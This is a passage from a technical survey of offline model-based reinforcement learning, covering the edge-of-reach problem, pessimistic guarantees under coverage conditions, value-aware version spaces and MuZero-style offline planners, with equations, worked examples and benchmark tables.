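Many of these scores were not obtained fully offline. Ni and colleagues, like most of the field, chose settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the real environment, which a user with only a log could not do. COMBO instead chose the settings that gave the lowest values on simulated pairs relative to logged ones.

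### Failure with a perfect model

If model errors were the main problem, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics should help. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Penalties based on model uncertainty are zero when the model is certain and correct, so MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become the same algorithm in this test. The table gives average D4RL scores over six runs, along with those of RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose.

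| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
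| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Performance collapsed on five of the nine datasets. It hardly changed on two of the HalfCheetah datasets, which fits the earlier finding that MOPO's penalty made no difference on HalfCheetah's mixed data.

The cause is the short rollouts. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of numbered cells, its log covers cells 1 to 5, and each rollout lasts two steps. From cell 5 it can reach cell 6 and then cell 7, where the rollout ends. The agent never acts in cell 7, so no update trains that cell's value, yet the update for cell 6 uses it in its target. If the value network gives cell 7 a value of 50, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ moving there from cell 6 appears to be worth 45, and moving from cell 5 to cell 6 appears to be worth 40.5. The policy then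 moves towards cell 7. When an update raises the network's value for cell 6, it also tends to raise the value of neighbouring cell 7, which raises the target again.

Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach, meaning that some policy can reach them at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach them earlier. An error of $\epsilon$ in the value of the final state adds $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate at step $t$ of a $k$-step rollout.

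They confirmed the cause in a simple two-dimensional environment with known dynamics, where episodes lasted 30 steps and rollouts lasted 10. Under the standard procedure, the policy learned to ignore the rewards and move towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

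RAVL applies the caution to the value function. It trains $N$ value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The networks give similar estimates at states where they have trained, so taking the minimum changes little there. At cell 7 their estimates differ, and the lowest one makes the cell unattractive. An extra term in the loss keeps the networks diverse. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored above 76 on all nine datasets, although Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of the diversity term for this test.

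### What remains of the exploitation account

On these benchmarks, exploitation of the learned model cannot explain the most extreme overestimates. Without a penalty, value estimates on one Walker2d dataset rose above $10^{10}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, estimates that large would require simulated rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but the simulated rewards averaged 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics. The planner was still selecting overestimates, but the errors were in the value function.

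Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked by accident, because models tend to be uncertain in the same places where values are untrained. They report correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks. These correlations are consistent with their explanation but don't rule out that the penalty also has other effects.

The experiment also covers fewer methods than their conclusion does. They expect COMBO to fail the same way, but its penalty depends on how common a state-action pair is in the log and doesn't disappear when the model is perfect. MOReL originally used a policy gradient planner, not the planner tested here, so the result may not apply to the original MOReL either.

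Model exploitation remains a separate problem. Boney and colleagues' planners chose action sequences by their predicted rewards, and the resulting plans failed in the real task. Untrained values at the end of a rollout cannot explain that failure. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for the main benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts, and that other environments may have both model exploitation and untrained values. In their experiments on learning from images, RAVL worked better with a penalty on model uncertainty.

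### Averaging over models

Ni and colleagues question whether an agent should plan for the worst at all. Their method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), treats the true model as unknown and maximizes the average return over a posterior, the probability distribution over models given the data:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p(m|D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,m)$ is the policy's value in model $m$. An ensemble of 100 networks stands in for the posterior. The policy is a recurrent network that takes the whole history of the episode as input, so it can work out which model fits its surroundings and adapt.

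Their illustration is a choice between two slot machines, where the log covers only one, which pays out half the time. A strongly pessimistic agent always plays the familiar machine and wins 50 of 100 plays on average. Suppose the other machine is equally likely to pay out 20% or 80% of the time. An agent that tries it ten times, then stays with it after at least five wins and otherwise returns to the familiar machine, averages about 63 wins. It averages about 46 if the new machine pays out 20% of the time and about 80 if it pays out 80% of the time.

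This gain comes from experimenting after deployment, even though the network's weights stay fixed. It doesn't help a robot that would be destroyed by a single fall. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters.

### Why NEUBAY needs long rollouts

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs some other protection against untrained values, and it gets this from long rollouts. After $H$ simulated steps, the target is in effect

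$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H\,Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}),$$

where $\hat h$ is the simulated history. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 1,000 in the final value adds 951 to the target after five steps, 366 after 100 and about 7 after 500. Longer rollouts give more weight to simulated rewards, so the model has to stay accurate for longer.

Several restraints make this possible:

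- NEUBAY stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the dataset.
- The networks normalize their internal features, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step.
- Logged transitions can make up most of the training data. Ni and colleagues recommend a share between 50% and 95%, compared with MOPO's 5%.
- The part of the network that encodes the history learns very slowly, which also slows the growth of overestimates.

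When NEUBAY stops a rollout, it uses the value estimate at that point and adds no negative reward, unlike MOReL, which gives a negative reward when it halts. A policy that quickly reaches unfamiliar states therefore gets short rollouts, and its estimated value can still depend on a value estimate that was not trained for those states.

With this stopping rule, the longest quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps in most tasks with 1,000-step episodes. When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold to the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 45.1, and at the 90th percentile it fell to 22.5. The scores fell because of severe overestimation, as Sims and colleagues' account would predict.

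### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

On average, NEUBAY scores below the best pessimistic model-based method on each benchmark. Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand, and AntMaze requires a four-legged robot to navigate a maze.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
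| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY did have the highest mean score on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Ni and colleagues group the datasets by quality and coverage, and NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the seven with medium quality and moderate coverage, and on five of the eleven with low quality. It was among the best on only three of the fifteen with medium quality and narrow coverage. On Hopper's medium data, for example, it scored 54.2, while the best pessimistic method scored 110.8.

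Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised that Hopper score to 105.8, so the low score was largely due to the lack of pessimism. But the best penalty strength differed between datasets. Across D4RL locomotion, the average stayed at about 80 with a mild penalty and fell to 57 with the strongest. Every penalty tested lowered the NeoRL average, and the penalties eliminated most of the performance in AntMaze.

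Adaptation during the episode explains only part of the results. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's access to its history, the D4RL locomotion average fell from 80.1 to 75.8, while the NeoRL average rose slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8. On these tasks, the long rollouts seem to matter much more than the experimenting that motivates the Bayesian objective. On AntMaze, however, the agent without a history failed almost completely.

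For agents that continue learning after deployment, the best level of caution seems to depend on whether the task changes. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pool of policies on the same fixed dataset, with different weights on predicted return and on low uncertainty, and then fine-tunes them with real interaction. The most pessimistic policy performed best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did when the dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal appeared across four settings with different tasks and data quality. The method therefore keeps several policies and learns during deployment which one to use in each state. Since this learning takes real trials, it doesn't help an agent that has to act safely from its first step.

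## What pessimism guarantees, and under which coverage conditions

Two slot machines, A and B, pay either 1 or 0 on each pull. A log contains 10,000 pulls of A, which paid 0.6 on average, and one pull of B, which paid 1. B's true average is 0.3. An agent that picks the machine with the highest observed average chooses B and earns about 0.3 less per pull than it would from A.

A pessimistic agent first subtracts a margin of error from each average. One such margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use as a starting point. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of $n$ independent results between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by at most

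$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.014 for A and 1.36 for B. The lower estimates are therefore 0.586 for A and −0.36 for B, so the pessimistic agent chooses A.

More pulls of A would not help the agent that picks the highest average, because the single pull of B gives a reward of 1 in 30% of logs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with normally distributed rewards, where picking the highest average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however many pulls of the better machine the log contains.

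### The inequality behind the guarantees

Let $L(\pi)$ be a lower estimate of a policy's true value $J(\pi)$. The estimate is valid if $L(\pi) \le J(\pi)$ for every policy. If the planner returns the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest lower estimate, then for any comparison policy $\pi_c$,

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_c) - L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_c) - L(\pi_c).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $L$ is valid for $\hat\pi$, and the right-hand one because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $L$. The planner's loss is therefore at most the amount by which $L$ undervalues the comparison policy, and uncertainty about all other policies does not affect this bound. In the slot machine example, the loss compared with always playing A is at most twice A's margin, or about 0.027, even though the agent knows almost nothing about B.

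Without pessimism, the planning loss comes from both undervaluing the best policy and overvaluing the chosen one. A valid lower estimate never overvalues a policy, so planning with it leaves only the loss from undervaluing the best one.

That remaining error can be large. Suppose the robot's jump succeeds 90% of the time, so it is worth 8.1 and the bridge 7. The log contains 10,000 bridge crossings and 50 jumps, 45 of them successful. Next-state values range from 0 to 10, so the discounted margins are 0.12 for the bridge and 1.73 for the jump. The lower estimates are then 6.88 for the bridge and 6.37 for the jump, so the robot takes the bridge, which is worth 1.1 less than the jump. With the same success rate, the log would need slightly more than 100 jumps for the robot to choose the jump.

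### A version space of models

For the robot, the agent could compute a margin for each action separately. With a large model class it needs another way to find a valid lower estimate. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, use a version space. Their algorithm, constrained pessimistic policy optimization (CPPO), starts with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models:

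1. Fit a model $\hat P_{\text{ML}}$ by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every model in the class whose predictions are close to those of $\hat P_{\text{ML}}$ on the data. The measure is the squared total-variation distance, averaged over the logged state-action pairs, which must not exceed a tolerance $\xi$.
3. Return the policy whose lowest value across the remaining models is highest.

The tolerance $\xi$ shrinks in proportion to $\ln|\mathcal{M}|/n$ for $n$ logged transitions. This is slow enough that the true model, if it is in the class, stays in the set with high probability. When it does, the estimate of a policy's value, which is its lowest value over the set, is a valid lower bound on its true value. A variant of CPPO instead keeps the models whose likelihood is close to the maximum, which is easier to compute.

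The guarantee assumes that $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true model, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the logged pairs are independent draws from a distribution $\rho$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it holds for all comparison policies at once:

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger_{\pi_c}\,\ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed numbers. Four times as much data halves the bound, and squaring the number of candidate models roughly doubles the data needed. For infinite classes, Uehara and Sun replace $|\mathcal{M}|$ with a measure of how many models it takes to approximate the whole class.

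The coverage constant is

$$C^\dagger_{\pi_c} = \sup_{P'\in\mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_c}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P^*)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P^*)^2\big]}.$$

The constant measures how much larger a candidate model's error can be where the comparison policy $\pi_c$ goes than where the data are. By the simulation lemma, the amount by which a model undervalues $\pi_c$ depends on the model's error along $\pi_c$'s path. On the data, every model in the version space is close to the truth, because the model and the truth are both close to $\hat P_{\text{ML}}$. The proof uses the constant to turn this small error on the data into a bound on the error along the path.

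$C^\dagger$ is never larger than the highest ratio between how often $\pi_c$ visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the data, and it can be much smaller. For example, suppose the log contains jumps over one gap, but the comparison policy jumps over a second gap. The ratio is infinite because the log has no jumps over the second gap. But if every model in the class gives both jumps the same success probability, a model that is wrong about the unlogged jump is equally wrong about the logged one. If the logged jump makes up 10% of the data and the unlogged jump makes up 10% of $\pi_c$'s occupancy, $C^\dagger$ is 1. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that both jumps are equally likely to succeed, which takes the place of the missing data.

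The comparison policy may even depend on the whole history of the episode. CPPO allows this because its version space depends only on the data, so a larger set of policies doesn't weaken the bound. In Jiang and Xie's corresponding theorem for methods that learn values without a model, the bound grows with the number of policies. Those methods also need their value class to contain the Bellman update of each of its members under the comparison policy. CPPO avoids this requirement, but it needs a model class that contains the exact transition model, which is usually a stronger requirement than a value class that contains the right value function.

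Finding the best worst-case policy exactly is intractable for neural networks, so RAMBO approximates the search with adversarial training. Uehara and Sun also analyse a Bayesian algorithm with no explicit pessimism, which repeatedly samples a model from the posterior and slightly improves the policy in that model. The algorithm also competes with covered policies, but only on average over problems drawn from the prior. If the prior is right, this result gives some support to Ni and colleagues' case against planning for the worst.

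### Error bars for each state and action

Pessimistic value iteration, by Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), applies pessimism in each Bellman update. As Jiang and Xie describe it, each round fits a prediction of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The fitting method must also supply an error bar $b(s,a)$ that is valid for every state-action pair. The algorithm subtracts the error bar from the prediction, picks the action with the highest resulting value in each state, and starts the next round from these lowered values.

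These values are valid lower estimates by induction. If the values from one round are too low everywhere, the exact update computed from them is too low as well. Subtracting the error bar makes sure that the fitted update does not exceed the exact one. After $K$ rounds, the loss over $K$ steps is at most

$$2\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\Big[\,b_K(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,b_{K-1}(s_1,a_1)+\dots+\gamma^{K-1}\,b_1(s_{K-1},a_{K-1})\Big],$$

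where $b_k$ is the error bar from round $k$, and the average is over the paths that the comparison policy takes in the real environment. Only error bars along those paths count.

Valid error bars are available when the update is a linear function of known features. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, each pair's error bar shrinks as one over the square root of its number of visits. Neural networks have no equally reliable error bars. A common heuristic treats the network's last layer as the features, but the guarantee no longer applies. MOPO's reward penalty works similarly but uses an ensemble instead of proved error bars.

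For problems with finitely many states and actions, the theory is nearly complete. Chen and colleagues present a version that runs value iteration on counted transition frequencies. It finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum using about

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. $S$ is the number of states, and $C^*$ is the highest ratio between the optimal policy's occupancy of a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer on every problem. The agent doesn't need to know $C^*$.

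To reach this rate, the error bars must reflect how much the next state's value varies. A Hoeffding-style error bar is sized for the widest possible variation, so it shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ crossings of the robot's bridge. The bridge always leads to the far side, so the observed variation is zero and a variance-based error bar shrinks as $1/N$.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C^* = 2$, the formula gives 2 million transitions to come within 1 point of the optimum, when the highest possible value is 10. The full table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries, so the data are too few to estimate the model accurately but enough to choose a good policy. CPPO's general bound gives 200 billion transitions for the same problem. It is larger because its proof is more general, and it is not evidence that CPPO would need that many.

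$C^*$ can also make a problem look harder than it is. If the data in this example are spread evenly over all 10,000 state-action pairs, and the optimal policy spends 10% of its time on one of them, $C^*$ is at least 1,000. Chen and colleagues describe a refined constant that caps the optimal policy's occupancy at $1/S$ before taking the ratio. This constant is at most 10 here, and many of the same bounds hold with it.

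### Covering one policy or all of them

A planner that optimizes an ordinary estimate needs data on every policy it might choose (all-policy coverage), since the estimate could overvalue any of them. A pessimistic planner needs data on only one good policy (single-policy coverage). For example, a tree with two actions per step and 20 steps has about a million paths, each a separate policy. Jiang and Xie point out that no dataset covers them all well, because the worst ratio of a path's probability under its policy to its frequency in the data is at least the number of paths. But if a tenth of the logged episodes follow the best path, the ratio for that policy is at most 10.

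Ross and Bagnell's loop runs the planner's policy and collects new data, so the initial data need not cover that policy. Pessimism removes the same requirement while using only a fixed dataset. However, the loop's new data can show that an unfamiliar policy is good, whereas a pessimistic planner will usually avoid that policy.

An agent choosing among slot machines can directly subtract a penalty based on each policy's coverage ratio, because the ratio is one over the machine's share of the log. In general the agent can't compute the ratio, because a policy's occupancy depends on the unknown transitions. A version space penalizes poorly covered policies without this calculation. Where data are limited, the remaining models give a policy a wider range of values, so the lowest value falls.

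Further structure weakens the coverage requirement. If transitions are linear in some features, the data must cover the combinations of features that the comparison policy encounters, not the individual states. Uehara and Sun prove a similar result when the agent must learn the features, provided that the behaviour policy gives enough probability to the comparison policy's actions. They also consider states made of separate components. If a robot's position and battery charge each have 100 levels and change independently, the data must cover the levels of each, but not all 10,000 combinations.

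Keeping each action close to the behaviour policy is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because probability ratios multiply across steps. If no action is more than 1.5 times as likely under the new policy as under the behaviour policy, a sequence of 20 actions can still be about 3,300 times as likely. Jiang and Xie add that the usual penalty, based on the logarithm of the ratio, permits very large ratios.

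### What the guarantees leave out

If the coverage constant is infinite, the bounds guarantee nothing. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. If the robot's log contains no jumps, pessimism will keep the robot on the bridge even if the jump never fails.

Pessimism doesn't guarantee that the new policy is at least as good as the old one either. Suppose the old policy always plays a machine whose average lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and another machine's average lies between 0.55 and 0.57. The other machine has the higher lower estimate, so a pessimistic agent switches and may give up as much as 0.35 per pull. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), which maximizes the worst-case advantage over a reference policy:

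$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal{M}_D}\;\big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The reference policy scores zero in every model, so the best score cannot be negative. If the version space contains the true model, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference. In the example, switching has a score of $0.55 - 0.9 = -0.35$, so the agent stays with the old machine.

Validity also depends on the model class. Suppose every model in the class gives the robot's jump at least an 80% chance of success, but the true chance is 70%. The lowest value for jumping in the version space is then 7.2 however much data the robot has, so it jumps and earns 6.3 on average instead of 7. Steier notes that existing guarantees assume an exactly correct class, and that offline learning with an incorrect one remains poorly understood.

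The inequality above suggests why this is difficult. Let $\tilde P$ be the best model in an imperfect class, and suppose it stays in the version space. The lower estimate of $\hat\pi$'s value is then at most $\hat\pi$'s value in $\tilde P$, which may exceed its true value. The loss bound must add the amount of this excess, which depends on the states $\hat\pi$ visits, and the data may not cover them. Unless $\tilde P$ is accurate everywhere, the guarantee therefore again requires data that cover the planner's own policy.

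### Version spaces built with a value-aware loss

CPPO builds its version space by comparing full transition probabilities. A decision-aware version space would instead keep every model that correctly predicts the average next-state value of each function in a chosen set $\mathcal{V}$. The analysis of such version spaces in the rest of this subsection, including the example, is original and unpublished.

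Grimm and colleagues proved that a value-equivalent set includes the true model whenever the model class does, so the lower estimate remains valid whichever functions $\mathcal{V}$ contains. But if $\mathcal{V}$ contains few functions, the set can be so large that the lower estimate is too low to be useful.

In the example with states $x$ and $y$, action $a$ leads to $x$ and action $b$ leads to $y$. Both states are worth 1 under the current policy, which never takes the 10-point action $d$ in $y$. A model predicts that the agent reaches $y$ with probability $p_a$ after $a$ and $p_b$ after $b$, and otherwise reaches $x$. The rewards are known, and the log contains plenty of data on every action.

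If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the current value function, every choice of $p_a$ and $p_b$ passes, because the average next-state value is always 1. The plan "$b$ then $d$" is worth $1 + 9p_b$ in the model, so its lowest value is 1, at $p_b = 0$. If $\mathcal{V}$ also contains the value function of a policy that plays $d$ in $y$, which gives $x$ the value 1 and $y$ the value 10, a model passes only if $1+9p_a = 1$ and $1+9p_b = 10$.

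| Version space built with | Models that remain | Lowest value of "$a$ then $d$" | Lowest value of "$b$ then $d$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| current value function | any $p_a$ and $p_b$ | 1 | 1 |
| current and improved value functions | $p_a=0$, $p_b=1$ | 1 | 10 |
| likelihood, unlimited data | $p_a=0$, $p_b=1$ | 1 | 10 |
| *True value* | | *1* | *10* |

In the top row, pessimism keeps the planner from relying on the swapped model's false estimate of 10 for "$a$ then $d$", but it does not rank "$b$ then $d$" above the current policy. More data would not help. With likelihood, however, 1,000 logged uses of $b$, all leading to $y$, rule out $p_b$ below about 0.997 at the 95% level, which puts the lower estimate at 9.97.

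The agent's planning method determines whether it finds the improved value function. A planner that compares only worst-case totals from $s$ gives every plan the same score, 1. A planner that improves the action in every state will switch to $d$ in $y$, because $d$ yields 10 there in every remaining model. This switch produces the value function that was missing from the loss, and the agent can then rebuild the version space without new data.

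Near-ties cause a milder version of the problem. Let $x$ pay 1.1, and suppose the version space tolerates errors of up to 0.05 in the average next-state value. Under the current value function, $x$ and $y$ differ by only 0.1, so $p_b$ can be as low as 0.5. The lowest value of "$b$ then $d$" is then 5.55, which is better than 1.1 but still below the true value of 10.

### When a value-aware version space loses the true model

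Grimm and colleagues' result concerns exact averages. The single-sample loss penalizes models for being random, so a version space built with it can exclude the true model. For the robot's jump, a model with success probability $q$ had a loss of $70-40q$. The minimum loss is 30, at $q=1$, while the true model has $q=0.7$ and a loss of 42.

A version space that keeps models within 5 points of the minimum loss contains only models with $q \ge 0.875$. The jump's lowest value across these models is 7.88, so a robot that plans for the worst case among them still jumps, and earns 6.3 instead of 7. More data would not help, because these are already expected losses. The robot needs the variance correction, or a regression like Ayoub and colleagues', which compares each observed value with the model's exact average.

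### Which value functions the loss must cover

The simulation lemma shows what makes a lower estimate useful as well as valid. A model's error about the comparison policy depends on how well it predicts that policy's value function $\hat V^{\pi_c}$, computed in the model, at the state-action pairs the policy really visits. Suppose that:

- $\mathcal{V}$ contains $\hat V^{\pi_c}$ for every model in the version space.
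- Every such model has a root-mean-square error of at most $\epsilon$ on the data for each function in $\mathcal{V}$.
- The comparison policy visits no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the data do.

If the true model is in the version space and the rewards are known, then

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{C}\;\epsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $C = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss in return is at most 1.8. This bound requires the data to cover the comparison policy's states and actions, which a log without jumps does not do. It also requires the training loss to cover that policy's value functions, a condition violated in the example with $x$ and $y$.

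For a single comparison policy, these conditions concern only that policy, but the agent doesn't know in advance which policy is good. To guarantee that it can find the best policy the data cover, the loss must cover the value functions of all policies the planner may choose. The earlier conclusion about value equivalence also applies here, but a missing value function has less serious consequences. With a valid version space, it can only make the planner miss a good plan, whereas without pessimism it can make the planner choose a bad plan because the model overvalues it.

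Farahmand and colleagues' 2017 loss already had a suitable form. It takes the worst value error over a class of functions at each state-action pair, and then averages over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\Big[\sup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-P^*(s'|s,a)\big)\,v(s')\Big|^2\Big].$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the current value function, this is the ordinary value-aware loss. If it contains every function between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the supremum equals $V_{\max}$ times the total-variation distance, which is the distance CPPO uses. CPPO therefore doesn't overlook errors because a value function was left out of $\mathcal{V}$, but it also counts errors that affect no policy's value. Candidate A, with the wrong odds for the screen, is at a total-variation distance of 0.4 from the true jump, while candidate B, with the wrong odds for landing, is at 0.2. As CPPO's tolerance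 tightens around the truth, it discards A before B, even though A's error is harmless.

Witness misfit, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2019 for agents that can explore, is built on the same idea. It uses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions of the state, action and next state, and looks for the one that best distinguishes the model from the environment:

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\,f(s,a,s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^*}\,f(s,a,s')\Big].$$

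The supremum is outside the average here, so errors in different states can cancel unless some test function changes sign between them. Learning works only if the class of test functions is rich enough to detect errors in the candidate models' own value functions. An associated quantity, the witness rank, bounds the number of exploration rounds the agent needs. Steier lists it among the measures that determine when learning in large state spaces takes a manageable amount of data.

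Minimax model learning, by Voloshin and colleagues (2021), addresses both kinds of coverage in one loss for fixed datasets. Alongside the value functions it uses a class $\mathcal{W}$ of weights on state-action pairs, and it chooses the model that minimizes

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal{W},\,v\in\mathcal{V}}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(\sum_{\tilde s}\hat P(\tilde s|s,a)\,v(\tilde s)-v(s')\Big)\Big]\Big|.$$

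The weights make the data resemble what another policy would have collected. If $w$ is the ratio of a policy's occupancy to the data distribution, and $v$ is that policy's value function in the model, the expression inside the absolute value is the model's error in that policy's value, up to the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. In the swapped model, if $a$ and $b$ appear equally often in the log, the weight for "$b$ then $d$" is 2 on $b$ and 0 on $a$. With the improved value function, the expression is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times (1-10) = -9$, which matches the 9 by which the model undervalues the plan. The loss has no variance penalty because it averages the differences before taking the absolute value.

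Minimizing this loss selects a single model, so it is not itself pessimistic. To protect a planner that uses that model, the two classes must include the weights and value functions of every policy the planner could choose. A pessimistic agent could instead keep all models with a small loss, and would then need the right weights and value functions only for the good policies it is meant to match. Both approaches require choosing classes that contain functions not yet known, and solving a minimax problem, which can be difficult with neural networks. If a policy uses an action missing from the log, the required weight is infinite, so no choice of $\mathcal{W}$ will help.

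## Pessimism combined with decision-aware models

Pessimistic algorithms usually train their models by maximum likelihood, and decision-aware models are mostly used by agents that keep collecting data. A few systems, however, train a model with a value-based loss on a fixed dataset and add some form of caution. The earliest work in this line, a version of MuZero, had no explicit caution.

### MuZero on a fixed dataset

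In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) adapted MuZero to fixed datasets with a procedure called Reanalyse. It reruns the tree search on stored states using the latest networks, then trains the policy head to match the new visit counts. The resulting system, MuZero Unplugged, uses the same losses as MuZero, without an uncertainty penalty or a term that ties the policy to the logged actions.

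On 46 Atari games with 200 million logged frames each, its median score was 265%, where 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of the agent that collected the data. The strongest baseline, which imitates only the logged actions that a value function rates as good, reached 156%.

With less data, the results were uneven. Schrittwieser and colleagues tried five games with 1% of the frames. MuZero Unplugged led in three, but in Pong it scored −16, while a pessimistic model-free method scored 19. On a cart-pole task with only 40 logged episodes, the model and value function overfitted. The best checkpoints averaged 594 points, but the score was 343 by the end of training. Two baselines scored above 850.

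The policy prior also restrains MuZero's search less when the log is fixed. The policy head still learns from the search, but the log doesn't change as the policy changes, so the prior can come to favour actions that the log hardly covers.

### One-step look-ahead

*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates when MuZero Unplugged fails. On three small control tasks, it did poorly with 1% of the data, and with 10% of the data it got worse as the dynamics network shrank. It failed to learn with too few search simulations, and also did poorly with many simulations when the search was deep. Limiting the depth recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests that errors were accumulating along the simulated paths.

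They also replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones while collecting data for Catch, a game with a maximum score of 1. With half the actions replaced, MuZero Unplugged scored 0.40 and their own method, ROSMO, scored 0.92.

ROSMO keeps MuZero's kind of model but looks only one step ahead. For each action, it adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state $\hat s'$, and subtracts the value of the current state. The result is the action's estimated advantage. The policy then trains towards

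$$p(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi(a|s)\,\exp\big(\hat r(s,a)+\gamma V(\hat s')-V(s)\big).$$

Suppose the robot currently chooses the bridge and the jump equally often. The bridge is worth 7 and the jump 6.3, so the current state is worth 6.65, and the advantage is 0.35 for the bridge and −0.35 for the jump. The new target gives the bridge a probability of 0.67. A separate regularization term raises the probability of logged actions whose estimated advantage is positive.

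On 12 Atari games, ROSMO reached 194% of the data-collecting agent's score and a scaled-down MuZero Unplugged reached 151%, averaged over the middle half of the scores. ROSMO passed 150% after one hour of training, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours on the same hardware.

Earlier results suggested that one step of lookahead might be enough. When Schrittwieser and colleagues used their fully trained networks to pick the action with the highest one-step value, the median score was 240%, close to the 265% from full search. However, those networks had trained on targets from deep search.

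ROSMO's value function is also cautious. Its training targets add several logged rewards to the value estimate at a later logged state. Because these targets use no planned actions, the value function converges to that of the behaviour policy. The targets never go out of date, but one-step look-ahead can then evaluate only a single change of action followed by the behaviour policy.

That can hide a good plan. In the example with states $x$ and $y$, suppose only 1% of the logged actions in $y$ are $d$. Then $y$ is worth 1.09 and $x$ is worth 1, so action $b$ looks just 0.09 better than $a$, and a small value error could make $a$ look better. A two-step search with an accurate model would find that $b$ followed by $d$ is worth 10.

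### RAMBO's narrow range of useful settings

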